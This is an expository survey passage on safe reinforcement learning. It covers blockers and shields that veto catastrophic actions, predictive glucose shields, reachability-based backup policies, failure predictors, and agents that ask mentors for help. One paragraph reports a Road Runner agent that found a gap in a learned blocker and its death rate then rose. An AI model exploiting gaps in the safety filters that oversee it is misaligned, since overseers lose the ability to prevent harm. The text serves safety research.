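A designer who can't train the mistakes out of an agent can still try to stop them from happening. A shield is a layer between a trained agent and the world that filters the agent's actions. The simplest kind is a blocker, a classifier that vetoes an action if it predicts a catastrophe. Kenton and colleagues gave their DQN agents a blocker in the lava gridworld. The procedure is as follows:

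1. While the agent trains, store every state with the action the agent took there, and label the pair according to whether a catastrophe followed.
2. After training, fit a separate neural network to these labels, so that it estimates the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a catastrophe.
3. In a new room, run the agent's highest-valued action through this classifier.
4. If the estimated probability exceeds a threshold, veto the action and check the one with the next highest value.
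5. If no action passes, end the episode.

An episode that ends at step 5 counts as unsolved but not as a catastrophe. This scoring is reasonable for a delivery robot, which can stop and wait, but not for a drone in flight.

The blocker learns from the same rooms as the agent, but it has better information about lava. A competent DQN agent's memory contains few steps into lava, but the blocker can learn from the whole training history, including early episodes when the agent kept walking into lava. The blocker's labels are also observed outcomes, whereas most of DQN's targets depend on its own estimates.

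### Human supervision on Atari games

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had used a blocker to keep an agent from causing catastrophes during training, rather than at deployment. A person watched the agent play an Atari game for the first 4.5 hours of training. Whenever the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the person substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. A classifier trained to imitate the person's decisions then took over for the rest of training.

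The researchers defined a catastrophe for each of three games, choosing ones that the agent could still avert at the last moment. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, it was the agent shooting its own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner, it was losing a life on the first level.

Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. When the human and then the blocker oversaw them, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders. In Road Runner, the death rate fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame.

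Saunders and colleagues also tried penalizing agents heavily for catastrophes without blocking their actions. These agents never stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this was because they forgot what they had learned. Even after an agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3. When the researchers switched learning off, attempted catastrophes fell from 0.012 to 0.003 per episode. This supports the earlier suggestion that a competent agent gradually loses its knowledge of dangers it no longer meets. A separate classifier with fixed weights doesn't have this problem.

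The Pong blocker also worked for agents it had not been trained with, including one that the researchers had rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. Road Runner was harder, because an agent could earn more points by dying at the right moment and replaying part of the first level. After 16 million frames, one agent discovered that it could get past an early version of the blocker by waiting for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen. Its death rate then rose almost to that of an agent without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistaken labels and retrained the blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20. Blocking is easier after deployment in this respect, because an agent that no longer learns can't search for such gaps.

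Human labour was the main obstacle to using the method elsewhere. The time required is

$$C = t_{\text{human}} \times \rho \times N_{\text{cat}},$$

where $t_{\text{human}}$ is the time a person needs per observation, $\rho$ is the number of observations per catastrophic one, and $N_{\text{cat}}$ is the number of catastrophic examples the classifier needs. In Pong these were 0.8 seconds, 166 and 120, which makes about four and a half hours. An agent that already avoided most catastrophes might produce only one example in 100,000 observations, and the same 120 examples would then take 110 days.

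Kenton and colleagues needed no human labels because a simulator can record catastrophes automatically. But their gridworld blocker had to recognise lava in rooms that were not in its training data, whereas Saunders and colleagues trained and used each Atari blocker in the same game.

### Gridworld results and false alarms

Compared with plain DQN, the blocker reduced catastrophes in unseen rooms, both alone and combined with the ensemble of nine agents. But with more than 100 training rooms, DQN with the blocker alone solved fewer unseen rooms than plain DQN. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the blocker blocked too many safe actions.

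Even a small rate of false alarms affects many episodes. If the classifier wrongly vetoes a safe step 3% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one wrongful veto in a ten-step episode is

$$1 - 0.97^{10} \approx 26\%.$$

Most vetoes may be wrong even if the classifier is fairly accurate, because dangerous steps are rare. Suppose an agent without a blocker chooses lava in 10 of every 1,000 steps, and the classifier catches nine of these. If it also vetoes about 30 of the 990 safe steps, about three out of four vetoes are false alarms. With ten-step episodes, the blocker lowers the catastrophe rate from about 10% to 1%, but false alarms disturb about a quarter of the episodes.

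When the classifier wrongly blocks a safe action, the agent can sometimes recover by trying its next-best action. In an open room, it may lose only a step or two. But in a corridor one cell wide, the agent has to turn back, and the classifier blocks it again when it returns because the same image always produces the same output. The agent then goes back and forth until time runs out.

This may also explain why the blocker hurt performance only above 100 training rooms. An agent trained on few rooms fails in many new rooms anyway, so wrongly blocking an action often doesn't change the outcome. A better agent succeeds more often, so a wrong block is more likely to turn a success into a failure. Alternatively, the blocker may have needed longer training to handle the greater variety of rooms, since Kenton and colleagues list only one training setting for it, 10,000 batches of 64 examples.

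A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lets more dangerous actions through. Kenton and colleagues' example uses a threshold of 0.5. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, this treats a wrongful veto as being as bad as a catastrophe. A designer who considers a catastrophe 99 times as bad as a wrongful veto should veto any action with more than a 1% probability of catastrophe. Saunders and colleagues started with a very low threshold and raised it until the agent could learn the game. A designer with few rooms would find this harder, because a classifier may look nearly perfect in its training rooms at almost any threshold. Choosing the threshold well requires extra rooms that neither the agent nor the classifier has trained on.

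### Why the blocker can miss a danger

A blocker that looks one step ahead can't prevent non-local catastrophes. In CoinRun, nothing bad happens in the step right after a fatal jump, so the jump gets the label "safe". Only the last step before the landing gets the label "catastrophe", and by then no action helps. Kenton and colleagues did not include a blocker in their CoinRun experiments.

Better labels would solve only part of the problem. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* suggests running a simulator backwards from an accident to find the action that made it unavoidable. In CoinRun, this would label the jump as the dangerous action. But the classifier would still have to predict, from a few training levels, which jumps clear which gaps, and the agent itself gets this wrong.

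The classifier also has to generalise from the same few environments as the agent. In the gridworld it was another fully connected network, so, as with DQN, nothing in its design made it treat lava the same way in every position. A blocker therefore helps less the more its mistakes coincide with the agent's, as with the members of an ensemble. Suppose an agent would step into lava in 10% of new rooms and the classifier misses 20% of dangerous steps. The catastrophe rate falls to 2% if the two kinds of mistake are unrelated, but stays at 10% if the classifier misses the lava in every room where the agent would step into it. The gridworld results show that the overlap was not complete, but Kenton and colleagues did not measure it.

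More advanced learned filters have the same weakness. *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025) describes a robot that predicts failures within a learned model of its surroundings. Even if the filter were optimal, it would assure safety only with respect to the data used to train the model and the failure classifier.

### Shields that don't have to generalise

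If a designer knows the rules of an environment, software can calculate which actions are safe. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates this in two small gridworlds, one with a slippery cliff where the agent has to reach the goal without touching lava, and one where it has to avoid being caught by an adversary. For the lava world, the software builds an explicit MDP and calculates the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching the lava. A shield can then reject actions that are too risky. The calculation covers the whole future, so it also accounts for a slide that ends in lava several steps later.

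Such a shield has no generalisation gap, but it needs a correct model of each new environment. In Kenton and colleagues' gridworld, the whole room is visible and lava is red, so a programmer could write a perfect blocker in a few lines. The gridworld is therefore interesting only as a stand-in for situations where nobody can write down the rule.

Another way to avoid the classifier's errors is to record individual mistakes. *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* adds a table to PPO that stores each catastrophic action the agent takes, along with the state it was in, and blocks the agent from taking that action in that state again. If the agent identifies its mistakes correctly, it never repeats one, and the table never blocks a safe action. Several agents can also share one table, so if one car in a fleet crashed, the others could avoid the same mistake.

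The experiment used a gridworld with a fixed layout in which lava occasionally appeared on some cells. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 10, and stepping into lava gave a reward of −1,000. About 94% of episodes had no lava. Over five runs, the agent with the table quickly converged to the best policy, while every other method repeated at least one mistake within the first 200 episodes. Two cautious agents almost never moved. Ten agents with a shared table reached the best policy about ten times faster than ten agents with separate tables.

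The table can't prevent a first mistake, so it would not help an agent that gets one attempt in an unseen room. The experiment's design also rules out generalisation, because the agent can't see the lava and receives only a label for the current arrangement. The paper proposes combining the table with a learned classifier, which could generalise while the table prevented exact repeats, but does not test this. The method also assumes that states are discrete, that the table fits in memory and that the agent can find out which action caused the harm.

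### Forecasting several steps ahead

A shield can deal with delayed harm, such as low glucose hours after an insulin dose, by predicting an action's later effects. Kwon and colleagues added a predictive shield to the diabetes agents that had trained on one patient and did worse on others.

Their forecasting model, BA-NODE, contains several neural networks that learn different patterns of change in glucose. To adapt to a patient, it takes records of that patient and finds the mixture of patterns that fits them best:

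$$w^* = \arg\min_w \; \lVert \tilde{G}w - \tilde{y} \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

Here $\tilde{G}$ contains the changes that each network predicts, $\tilde{y}$ contains the actual changes, and $w$ contains the mixture weights. The last term discourages extreme weights. The networks stay fixed. In two-hour forecasts, the average error was 2.8 mg/dL, compared with 4.1 for a transformer model.

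What the shield does depends on the current glucose level:

- **Below 60 mg/dL**, it recommends carbohydrates and blocks insulin, without consulting the forecast.
- **From 60 to 80**, it leaves the agent's choice alone. Noise in this range made the shield overreact and recommend carbohydrates again and again.
- **At 80 or above**, it takes the insulin doses that the agent considers most likely, combines each with every possible meal size, and forecasts the result. It penalises any combination whose forecast falls below 80 or rises above an upper threshold.

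The penalty lowers an action's probability but does not rule it out. For example, a penalty of 5 on the logarithm of the probability divides an action's odds by about 148, so an action that the agent would have chosen 90% of the time is still chosen about 6% of the time.

The threshold of 80 leaves a margin of 10 above the clinical limit of 70. Kwon and colleagues prove a theorem about such margins. Let $\hat{G}_\tau$ be the forecast and $G_\tau$ the true glucose level at time $\tau$. Suppose that for any action, the forecast is too high by at most $\varepsilon$ throughout the forecast period, with probability at least $1-\alpha$:

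$$\Pr\left(\max_{\tau}\,\big(\hat{G}_\tau - G_\tau\big) \le \varepsilon\right) \ge 1 - \alpha$$

If the shield permits only actions whose forecast stays at or above $70 + \varepsilon$, the true level stays at or above 70 with probability at least $1-\alpha$. For example, if $\varepsilon = 10$, a forecast of at least 80 that is at most 10 too high means a true level of at least 70.

The theorem's assumption is difficult to meet because it concerns the largest overestimate during the whole period, for every action the shield might permit. An average error of 2.8 therefore doesn't show that a margin of 10 is enough. Kwon and colleagues trained the forecaster on records from a trained policy, which may contain few of the dangerous doses that the shield has to recognise. Even a forecaster that is right 99% of the time will allow harm if the remaining 1% are the occasions on which it approves a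 dangerous dose. Kwon and colleagues also acknowledge that unannounced meals or acute stress may invalidate the forecasts.

The guarantee is also limited in practice. It applies to one decision at a time, and the agent makes 288 a day, so with $\alpha$ at 1% the theorem would allow up to about three bad decisions a day. The guarantee doesn't cover the range from 60 to 80, where the forecast check is off, or the penalised actions that the agent sometimes takes anyway.

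The measured benefits are still substantial. The table shows how the shield changed results for unseen patients. Variability is the standard deviation of glucose as a percentage of its mean, so a positive change in the last column means that variability got worse.

| Algorithm | Time in range, type 1 (points) | Time in range, type 2 with pump (points) | Time in range, type 2 without pump (points) | Variability, type 2 without pump (points) |
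|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | +4.7 | +13.5 | +5.2 | −2.8 |
| CUP | −0.2 | +4.2 | +3.7 | −3.9 |
| FOCOPS | +3.1 | +3.5 | +5.4 | −1.5 |
| CRPO | +7.8 | +8.0 | +11.8 | −7.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | +8.1 | +14.2 | +4.5 | +4.4 |
| RCPO | +6.9 | +12.7 | +0.9 | +5.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | +5.8 | +4.1 | +0.7 | +5.5 |
| PCPO | −0.1 | +2.0 | +2.9 | −0.5 |

The best result, for PPO-Lagrangian in type 2 patients with a pump, is 3.4 more hours in range per day. The average gain over all 24 combinations is 5.6 points, and the gains of 13 to 14 points in the paper's abstract are the best cases. For type 1, the average gain across all eight algorithms is 4.5 points. Kwon and colleagues give 6.08, which is close to the average of the six that improved.

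PCPO gained little and still kept patients in range less than half of the time. The shield can only shift probability among the actions that the agent proposes, so it can't help much when all of them are bad. A simpler shield with fixed rules sometimes did better in such cases, but it often made good agents worse. The simpler shield corrected high glucose with a large dose, which caused low glucose, so it then recommended eating, and so on. Kwon and colleagues also count CUP among the poor agents, but before shielding it had the highest average time in range on unseen patients, so a weak agent can't fully explain CUP's result.

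Without a pump, glucose varied more with the shield under three algorithms, even though time in range rose slightly. A shield can therefore improve one measure of safety while worsening another.

With the shield, PPO-Lagrangian kept unseen patients in range about 87% of the time, close to the 85% it achieved for its training patients without one. The shield might have helped the training patients too, so this does not show that it closed the generalisation gap. The shield also had records of each new patient, which the agent did not use. If the shield's general training data included the test patients as well, it had even less need to generalise. An agent that could adapt to the same records might have improved without a shield. The shield is no less useful to a clinic that has such records, but the gain comes from extra information as well as from filtering.

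### Shielding against a cost budget

Kwon, Moeini and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield for SCARED, the agent that adapts to a new environment by reading its own history there. SCARED already receives a cost budget, but nothing checks its individual actions against what is left of the budget. The shield, called Q-Barrier, estimates the future cost of each action with several networks and uses the highest estimate. When the agent has a fixed list of actions, each one gets the weight

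$$w(a) = \pi(a)\, e^{-\max(0,\; \hat{Q}_C(a) - B)},$$

where $\pi(a)$ is the agent's own probability for the action, $\hat{Q}_C(a)$ is the estimated future cost and $B$ is the remaining budget. An action that fits the budget keeps its weight. One that would exceed it by 2 keeps about 14%.

The researchers prove that the safety margin, the budget minus the estimated future cost, shrinks from one step to the next by no more than the errors in the cost estimate and the learned model. They note that this does not guarantee safety over a whole episode, because the agent can still choose an action that exceeds the budget.

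In the grid with hidden obstacles, Q-Barrier raised the average return from 0.62 to 0.90 and lowered the average cost from 1.66 to 0.87. It also improved both measures for a simulated four-legged robot. With another running robot, it lowered the cost by 81% but also lowered the return by 39%. The learned model's prediction errors were largest on that task, which may have made the shield too cautious.

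The results are less encouraging for catastrophes that must not happen even once. In two navigation tasks, the shield led to higher costs than SCARED alone at first, and to lower costs only from the second or third episode. Budget violations were also concentrated at budgets near zero, which an operator would choose for fatal accidents. Even with a budget of zero, the formula lets a step that certainly leads into lava keep 37% of its weight if lava has a cost of 1. A designer could fix this by giving lava a much higher cost, but would then have to choose the size of a penalty again.

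### A backup policy with a guarantee

Blocking a moving robot's action helps little unless a better action replaces it. In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues (2022) trained two policies for a robot that navigates rooms with a camera. The performance policy steers the robot toward the goal. The backup policy is trained only to keep the robot safe, and it takes over when a safety critic, a network that estimates danger, outputs a value above a threshold.

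The critic comes from reachability analysis, which asks whether a system can still avoid failure from where it is. In its basic form, the value of a state is

$$V(s) = \max\big\{\, g(s),\; \min_a V(s') \,\big\},$$

where $g(s)$ is positive if the robot has collided and more negative the further it is from any obstacle, and $s'$ is the next state. The value is therefore the closest the robot will come to failure if it does its best to stay safe from now on. A robot two metres from a wall but too fast to stop has a positive value, so the critic can raise the alarm before the last step.

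The reachability critic also gets more information out of each environment than a classifier with yes-or-no labels. The classifier treats a robot that misses a table by a centimetre the same as one that misses it by a metre, while the critic learns from the near miss. Hsu and colleagues report that their critic led to far fewer safety violations than critics with yes-or-no labels, in training and in real use.

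Before entering the real world, the robot trains in a simulator and then in a more realistic "Lab" stage, where the shield already protects it while it explores. Both policies also receive a random number that selects one of several learned ways of moving, such as taking a specific path to the target, an example from the survey *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024). In the Lab stage, the robot learns which of these ways of moving to prefer, and the PAC-Bayes theorem then gives a guarantee for new environments.

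This guarantee covers the agent and its shield together, and it assumes that the real environments come from the same distribution as the Lab ones. The critic doesn't have to be accurate, because a bad critic would show up as poor results in the Lab environments. The guaranteed rates of success and safety were between 70% and 90%, so even the highest allows failure in one in ten new environments.

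Hsu and colleagues tested the system on a four-legged robot in ten real indoor spaces, with three runs in each. They counted successes, unfinished runs and failures separately, matching the division into solved rooms, timeouts and catastrophes. Thirty runs are enough to show that the method works on a real robot, but even thirty without a failure would only rule out failure rates above about 10%.

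## Predicting a catastrophe and asking for help

Shields act automatically, but an agent in danger could also ask a person to take over. It would need a signal that rises before a catastrophe. Kenton and colleagues tested whether disagreement among five PPO agents could provide that signal in CoinRun, where averaging the same five agents had hardly reduced catastrophes.

### The CoinRun predictor

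Each PPO agent also estimates the value of its current state, so five agents give five estimates for every screen, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$. Kenton and colleagues combined them into a single score,

$$U = \alpha\mu + \beta\sigma,$$

and the agent requests help when $U$ passes a threshold. A low mean suggests that the attempt is going badly, and a high deviation suggests that training did not prepare the agents for this situation. Both raise the score if $\alpha$ is negative and $\beta$ is positive.

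For example, let $\alpha = -1$ and $\beta = 1$, so that the score is the standard deviation of the estimates minus their mean. If the five estimates are 4, 4, 3, 5 and 4, the mean is 4, the standard deviation is about 0.6 and the score is about −3.4. If they are 4.5, 4, −4, 3.5 and −3, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is about 3.7 and the score is about 2.7. With a threshold of zero, the agent would ask for help only in the second case.

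The mean value alone can't distinguish lava from other failures, because lava and timeouts have the same penalty in this version of CoinRun. An agent that is hopelessly stuck can also have a low value.

To test the score, Kenton and colleagues ran the ensemble once through each of 1,000 new levels. They called a step positive if a catastrophe followed within a chosen window of 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps, and negative otherwise. The true positive rate is the share of positive steps that trigger a request, and the false positive rate is the share of negative steps that do. A more sensitive threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots the first rate against the second at every threshold, and the area under it (AUC) is the probability that a random positive step has a higher score than a random negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

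For agents trained on 10 levels, with a window of one step, a score that included disagreement, measured by the deviation, predicted catastrophes better than one that used only the mean. This advantage shrank with a longer window and with more training levels, which ranged up to 200. Catastrophes were much easier to predict one step ahead than ten, with or without the deviation.

Kenton and colleagues don't explain why disagreement became less useful with more levels. Perhaps the agents' estimates grew more alike, so that most of the remaining mistakes were common to all five. If so, disagreement is most useful when there are few training environments, which is when a designer needs it.

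The error bands in the plots come from ten random resamplings of the recorded steps. There was only one group of five agents for each number of training levels, so the bands don't show how much the result would change with newly trained agents. The one-step window also has only one positive step per catastrophe, so if the ensemble died in a fifth of the levels, the curve would be based on 200 positive steps.

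### What the alarm would be worth

An ROC curve does not show how often an alarm is right, because that also depends on how rare catastrophes are. Suppose that 1% of steps precede a catastrophe, and that the alarm has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. Out of 10,000 steps, 100 precede a catastrophe and 80 of those trigger an alarm. So do 990 of the other 9,900. The share of correct alarms is

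$$\frac{80}{80 + 990} \approx 7\%.$$

For half of the alarms to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.8%.

Even a 1% false-positive rate is probably too high for a one-step window. If one episode in five ended in lava and episodes averaged 100 steps, only one step in 500 would come right before a catastrophe, and fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct. With a ten-step window, about 14% would be correct.

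The alarm would interrupt one in every ten steps of ordinary play, so often that the person might as well control the agent directly. A dozen false alarms for each real one could otherwise be worthwhile, if each took only a few seconds and the real one saved a life.

Timing is a worse problem. The predictor works best one step before a catastrophe, but a fatal jump in CoinRun lasts about five steps, so by then the agent is in mid-air and even a skilled player cannot save it. Kenton and colleagues tested only the prediction and never handed over control, so they did not measure the catastrophe rate of an agent that gets help.

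A ten-step warning would come about five steps before take-off, which is early enough if the person reacts quickly. But the predictor then has to predict what the agent will do as well as whether that is dangerous. PPO agents sample their actions at random, so whether this one will jump depends partly on chance. One-step warnings would be enough for local catastrophes, such as stepping into lava in the gridworld, but a blocker can already handle those without a person.

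### Guarantees for a failure predictor

In *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control*, Farid, Snyder and colleagues (2022) take a robot's policy as given and train a second network to predict success or failure at each step from recent sensor observations. They count errors by episode instead of by step. A false positive is a successful episode with at least one alarm, and a false negative is a failed episode with no alarm before the failure.

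This is a much stricter standard for false alarms, because a predictor that raised one on 10% of steps, independently, would raise at least one in almost every successful 100-step episode.

Counting errors by episode also makes a guarantee possible. The steps within an episode depend on one another, but the environments are drawn independently, and the predictor is counted as right or wrong once in each. The PAC-Bayes theorem that Majumdar and colleagues used for policies therefore also applies to predictors, with the predictor's error in place of the policy's cost. For example, suppose a predictor is trained on 1,000 environments, the divergence is 20, and the predictor is wrong in 5% of its training episodes. The simplified bound then guarantees, with 99% confidence, that it would be wrong in at most about 17% of new episodes.

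The total error can be misleading when failures are rare. If a policy fails in 2% of environments, a predictor that never raises an alarm is wrong only 2% of the time but misses every failure. Farid and colleagues therefore let the designer weight missed failures more heavily than false alarms, and derive bounds for the weighted errors too. They tested the method on a drone that had to avoid obstacles and on a robot arm that grasped objects, in simulation and on hardware. They report that the bounds were close to the measured error rates and that the alarms made the robots safer. The drone, for example, could stop before it hit an obstacle hidden from its camera.

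The guarantee doesn't cover the timing problem in CoinRun, because an alarm one step before a crash counts as a success. The designer could easily fix this by counting only alarms that come a minimum number of steps before the failure, such as ten. The theorem would still hold, although the measured error would probably rise.

A shortage of environments is harder to get around. The predictor needs examples of the policy failing, and an agent that has mastered its training rooms rarely fails there. Reusing those rooms would also invalidate the guarantee, because the agent's behaviour in them doesn't represent how it behaves in new ones. The designer therefore needs separate rooms for the predictor. If the agent fails in 5% of them, 1,000 rooms provide only 50 failures. Even if the finished predictor caught all of 50 new failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of failures it misses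 would be about 6%.

Conformal prediction, another statistical method, makes a slightly weaker assumption about the environments. But Farid and colleagues point out that its usual guarantee is an average over possible training sets, so it doesn't give high confidence in the particular predictor the designer ends up with.

### Why learning alone fails when mistakes are final

An agent with no simulator has to learn about danger in the real world. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difficulty with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". The agent has two untried actions. One leads to high reward forever (Heaven) and the other to low reward forever (Hell), and nothing indicates which is which. An agent that picks the first action with probability $q$ ends up in Hell with probability $1-q$ if the first action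 is the good one, and with probability $q$ if it is the bad one. One of these probabilities is always at least one half, so no strategy is safe in both cases. Most learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any mistake or that someone resets it.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) work out when asking a mentor for help is enough to avoid catastrophe. At each step $t$, the agent sees an input $x_t$ and either chooses an action $y_t$ or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do, $\pi^m(x_t)$. The payoff $\mu_t(x,y)$ is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened yet. The agent never observes this probability and learns only from the mentor's answers.

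The probability of getting through all $T$ steps is the product of the payoffs, and the agent's regret is how far it falls short of the mentor:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, \pi^m(x_t)) - \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t, y_t)$$

The goal is for both the expected regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as $T$ grows. This is demanding because an agent that is 99.9% safe at every step has only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps.

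The guarantee is relative to the mentor. An agent that learns from a reckless mentor may become just as reckless.

### Transferring the mentor's answers

To ask less often over time, the agent has to reuse old answers. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation, which means that an action the mentor chose in a similar situation is nearly as safe as the one they would choose now:

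$$\left|\,\mu_t(x, \pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x, \pi^m(x'))\,\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

If $L$ is 2 and two situations are 0.01 apart, copying the old answer changes the chance of avoiding a catastrophe by at most 2 percentage points.

Whether this assumption is reasonable depends on how one measures similarity. In a lava room, moving the lava by one cell can turn a safe step into a fatal one, so almost identical pictures may need different actions. A better measure would treat the two rooms as very different and all situations with lava on the agent's left as alike. Plaut and colleagues give a medical example in their 2025 paper. If the risk of cancer jumped at a spot size of 3 mm, a suitable measure would have to put a 3.1 mm spot far from a 3 mm one. Their algorithm needs only the distance to the nearest earlier case, not the full representation behind it. But a measure that gives the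 right distances already contains much of what the agents in the lava rooms failed to learn.

Local generalisation alone is not enough. Plaut and colleagues prove in the 2024 paper that if the share of questions goes to zero, the worst-case regret goes to 1. A catastrophe is then almost certain, even though the mentor never causes one. The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections and chooses by coin toss which of two actions is safe in each, so an answer in one section provides no information about any other.

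For example, suppose there are a million steps, 31,623 sections and 1,000 questions, and $L$ is 1. The agent has to guess in at least 97% of the sections, and about half of its guesses are wrong. Each wrong action carries a risk of catastrophe of at most about 1 in 63,000, and the average risk is half that. But the agent takes nearly half a million wrong actions, so its chance of avoiding a catastrophe is only about 2%.

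### When asking works

The positive result needs the mentor's policy to belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in ordinary conditions, where mistakes aren't fatal. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Give every candidate policy in the class a weight, and at each step draw one with a probability that depends on its weight.
2. Find the nearest earlier case in which the mentor took the action that this policy proposes. If that case is too far away, ask the mentor and copy the answer.
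3. Otherwise, take the proposed action.
4. On a small random share of steps, ask anyway, and reduce the weight of the policies that disagree with the mentor.

The random questions limit the number of mistakes, while the distance check limits the cost of each one. For inputs with $n$ dimensions, the algorithm keeps both the expected regret and the expected number of questions below a limit:

$$\text{regret} \lesssim \frac{L\,d\log T}{\sigma\,T^{1/(2n+1)}}, \qquad \text{questions} \lesssim T^{\,1-1/(4n+2)}\left(D^n + \frac{d\log T}{\sigma}\right)$$

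Here $d$ measures the complexity of the class, $D$ is the largest distance between inputs, and $\sigma$ (unrelated to the deviation above) is smaller when the inputs are allowed to be more concentrated. $\lesssim$ means "at most, up to a constant factor". As $T$ grows, the chance of a catastrophe approaches the mentor's, and the agent asks for help on a shrinking share of steps.

The 2025 paper extends this to an agent that also has to earn reward, in an MDP where some states are impossible to leave and nobody resets the agent. Plaut and colleagues define regret as the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point minus the agent's total reward, so an agent that enters Hell falls further behind the mentor at every later step. They prove that an algorithm with a general guarantee of avoiding catastrophes also keeps the agent's path close enough to the mentor's to earn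 nearly the same reward. Regret and the number of questions both grow as $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

This grows only slightly more slowly than $T$. With one dimension, the share of steps on which the agent asks a question shrinks as $T^{-1/4}$, so ignoring constants it falls to 10% after 10,000 steps. With ten dimensions, it shrinks as $T^{-1/22}$ and takes $10^{22}$ steps to reach 10%. The results therefore prove that safe learning with a mentor is possible in principle, but Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for use. They expect that an initial set of data would help a lot, because the mentor would no longer have to cover every region. Training in simulated rooms could provide such data for the agents in the lava experiments.

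They also acknowledge that the algorithm needs perfect distances, which amounts to needing a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations. Experiments with trained agents suggest that existing detectors are far from perfect.

### Agents that ask too late

Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, used CoinRun levels with a moved coin. Langosco and colleagues had found that agents run past the coin to the right-hand end of these levels. The mentor was a second PPO agent that had trained on levels with a moved coin. Whenever the first agent asked for help, the mentor chose its action for that step. Each test covered 1,000 levels.

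In the simplest methods, the agent asks for help when it seems unsure of its action, for example because its most probable action has a low probability. Trinh and colleagues tried five measures of this kind, with thresholds based on the agent's behaviour in training. All five did better than the agent alone, and none was clearly better than the others. But the agent mostly asked for help after it had reached the far wall and found no coin there, and rarely when it passed the coin.

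A mentor who helps late can still walk the agent back to a missed coin, but could not help an agent that had already landed in lava.

The researchers then tried Deep SVDD, an anomaly detector that trains a network to map familiar observations into as small a sphere as possible and treats anything mapped far from the centre as unfamiliar. It did barely better than the measures of action uncertainty when applied to the raw screen, and clearly better when applied to the agent's internal representation of the screen. In the second case, however, its requests for help had no connection with the appearance of the coin.

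Asking for help at random did about as well as the anomaly detector and significantly better than the action-based methods. Trinh and colleagues suspect this is because random requests occur throughout the level, so the mentor can steer the agent before it goes wrong.

Two further policies for choosing whether the agent or the mentor acts were trained directly on the test levels. This would be cheating in a real application, but it shows how much better an agent could do. Both policies did far better than every other method, and better than the mentor acting alone. The policy given the screen asked for help on 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The policy given only the agent's internal representation asked less often when the coin was visible (6.1%) than when it wasn't (13.4%), and mostly asked near ledges.

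Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's internal representation doesn't include the coin. If so, the agent couldn't notice that the coin was in the wrong place. However, the evidence is indirect. Coins were often on ledges, so asking for help near ledges was a good strategy whether or not the representation included the coin. A more direct test would be to train a small classifier to detect the coin from the representation. If the classifier failed, the conclusion would be much better supported.

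### A benchmark for asking

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) makes a larger comparison, across 19 environments: three from MiniGrid, eleven from Procgen and five in which a robot arm follows instructions. At every step, a coordination policy decides whether the agent (the novice) or an expert acts. The expert is available only at test time. Each step the expert takes subtracts a fraction $\alpha$ of the expert's average reward per step. If an expert earns a reward of 10 in 50 steps and $\alpha$ is one half, each step of help subtracts 0.1. The final score combines results over several values of $\alpha$, so it doesn't depend on a single penalty.

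Danesh and colleagues compared 23 methods and more than 2,600 policies across 19 environments. No method came first in more than three environments. Asking for help at random, with a tuned probability, beat more sophisticated methods in several environments. Methods based on the novice's action probabilities significantly outperformed Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19. In Trinh and colleagues' earlier test, however, the best version of Deep SVDD had come out ahead. A designer therefore can't choose a method without testing it on the task at hand.

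Testing is difficult when the designer has no access to the new environments or the expert. Danesh and colleagues simulate the situation within the training environments. They train a deliberately weaker novice, use the original novice as the expert, and choose the threshold for asking for help that works best for this pair. Methods tuned this way did best in 14 of the 19 environments. In the other five, a fixed rule did best, such as always using the expert or tossing a coin at every step.

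This idea is attractive for a designer with few environments, because a novice trained on half of them would find the other half new. The main text describes the weaker novice in roughly this way, as one with a limited number of training tasks. According to the appendix, however, the weaker novices in MiniGrid and Procgen trained on the same distribution for half as long. A half-trained agent is probably unsure in many places, while an agent that has mastered a few levels may be confident and wrong in new ones. This difference may partly explain why CoinRun was one of two environments where choosing the threshold with access to the real test conditions would have helped noticeably.

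The thresholds were not the main problem in most environments. Danesh and colleagues trained a neural network on the test environments to decide when to ask, and performance improved substantially in 10 of the 19. They conclude that a simple threshold on one number is too crude. Adding the raw observation to the network's inputs helped in 15 environments, which fits Trinh and colleagues' finding that the agent's own representation leaves out important information.

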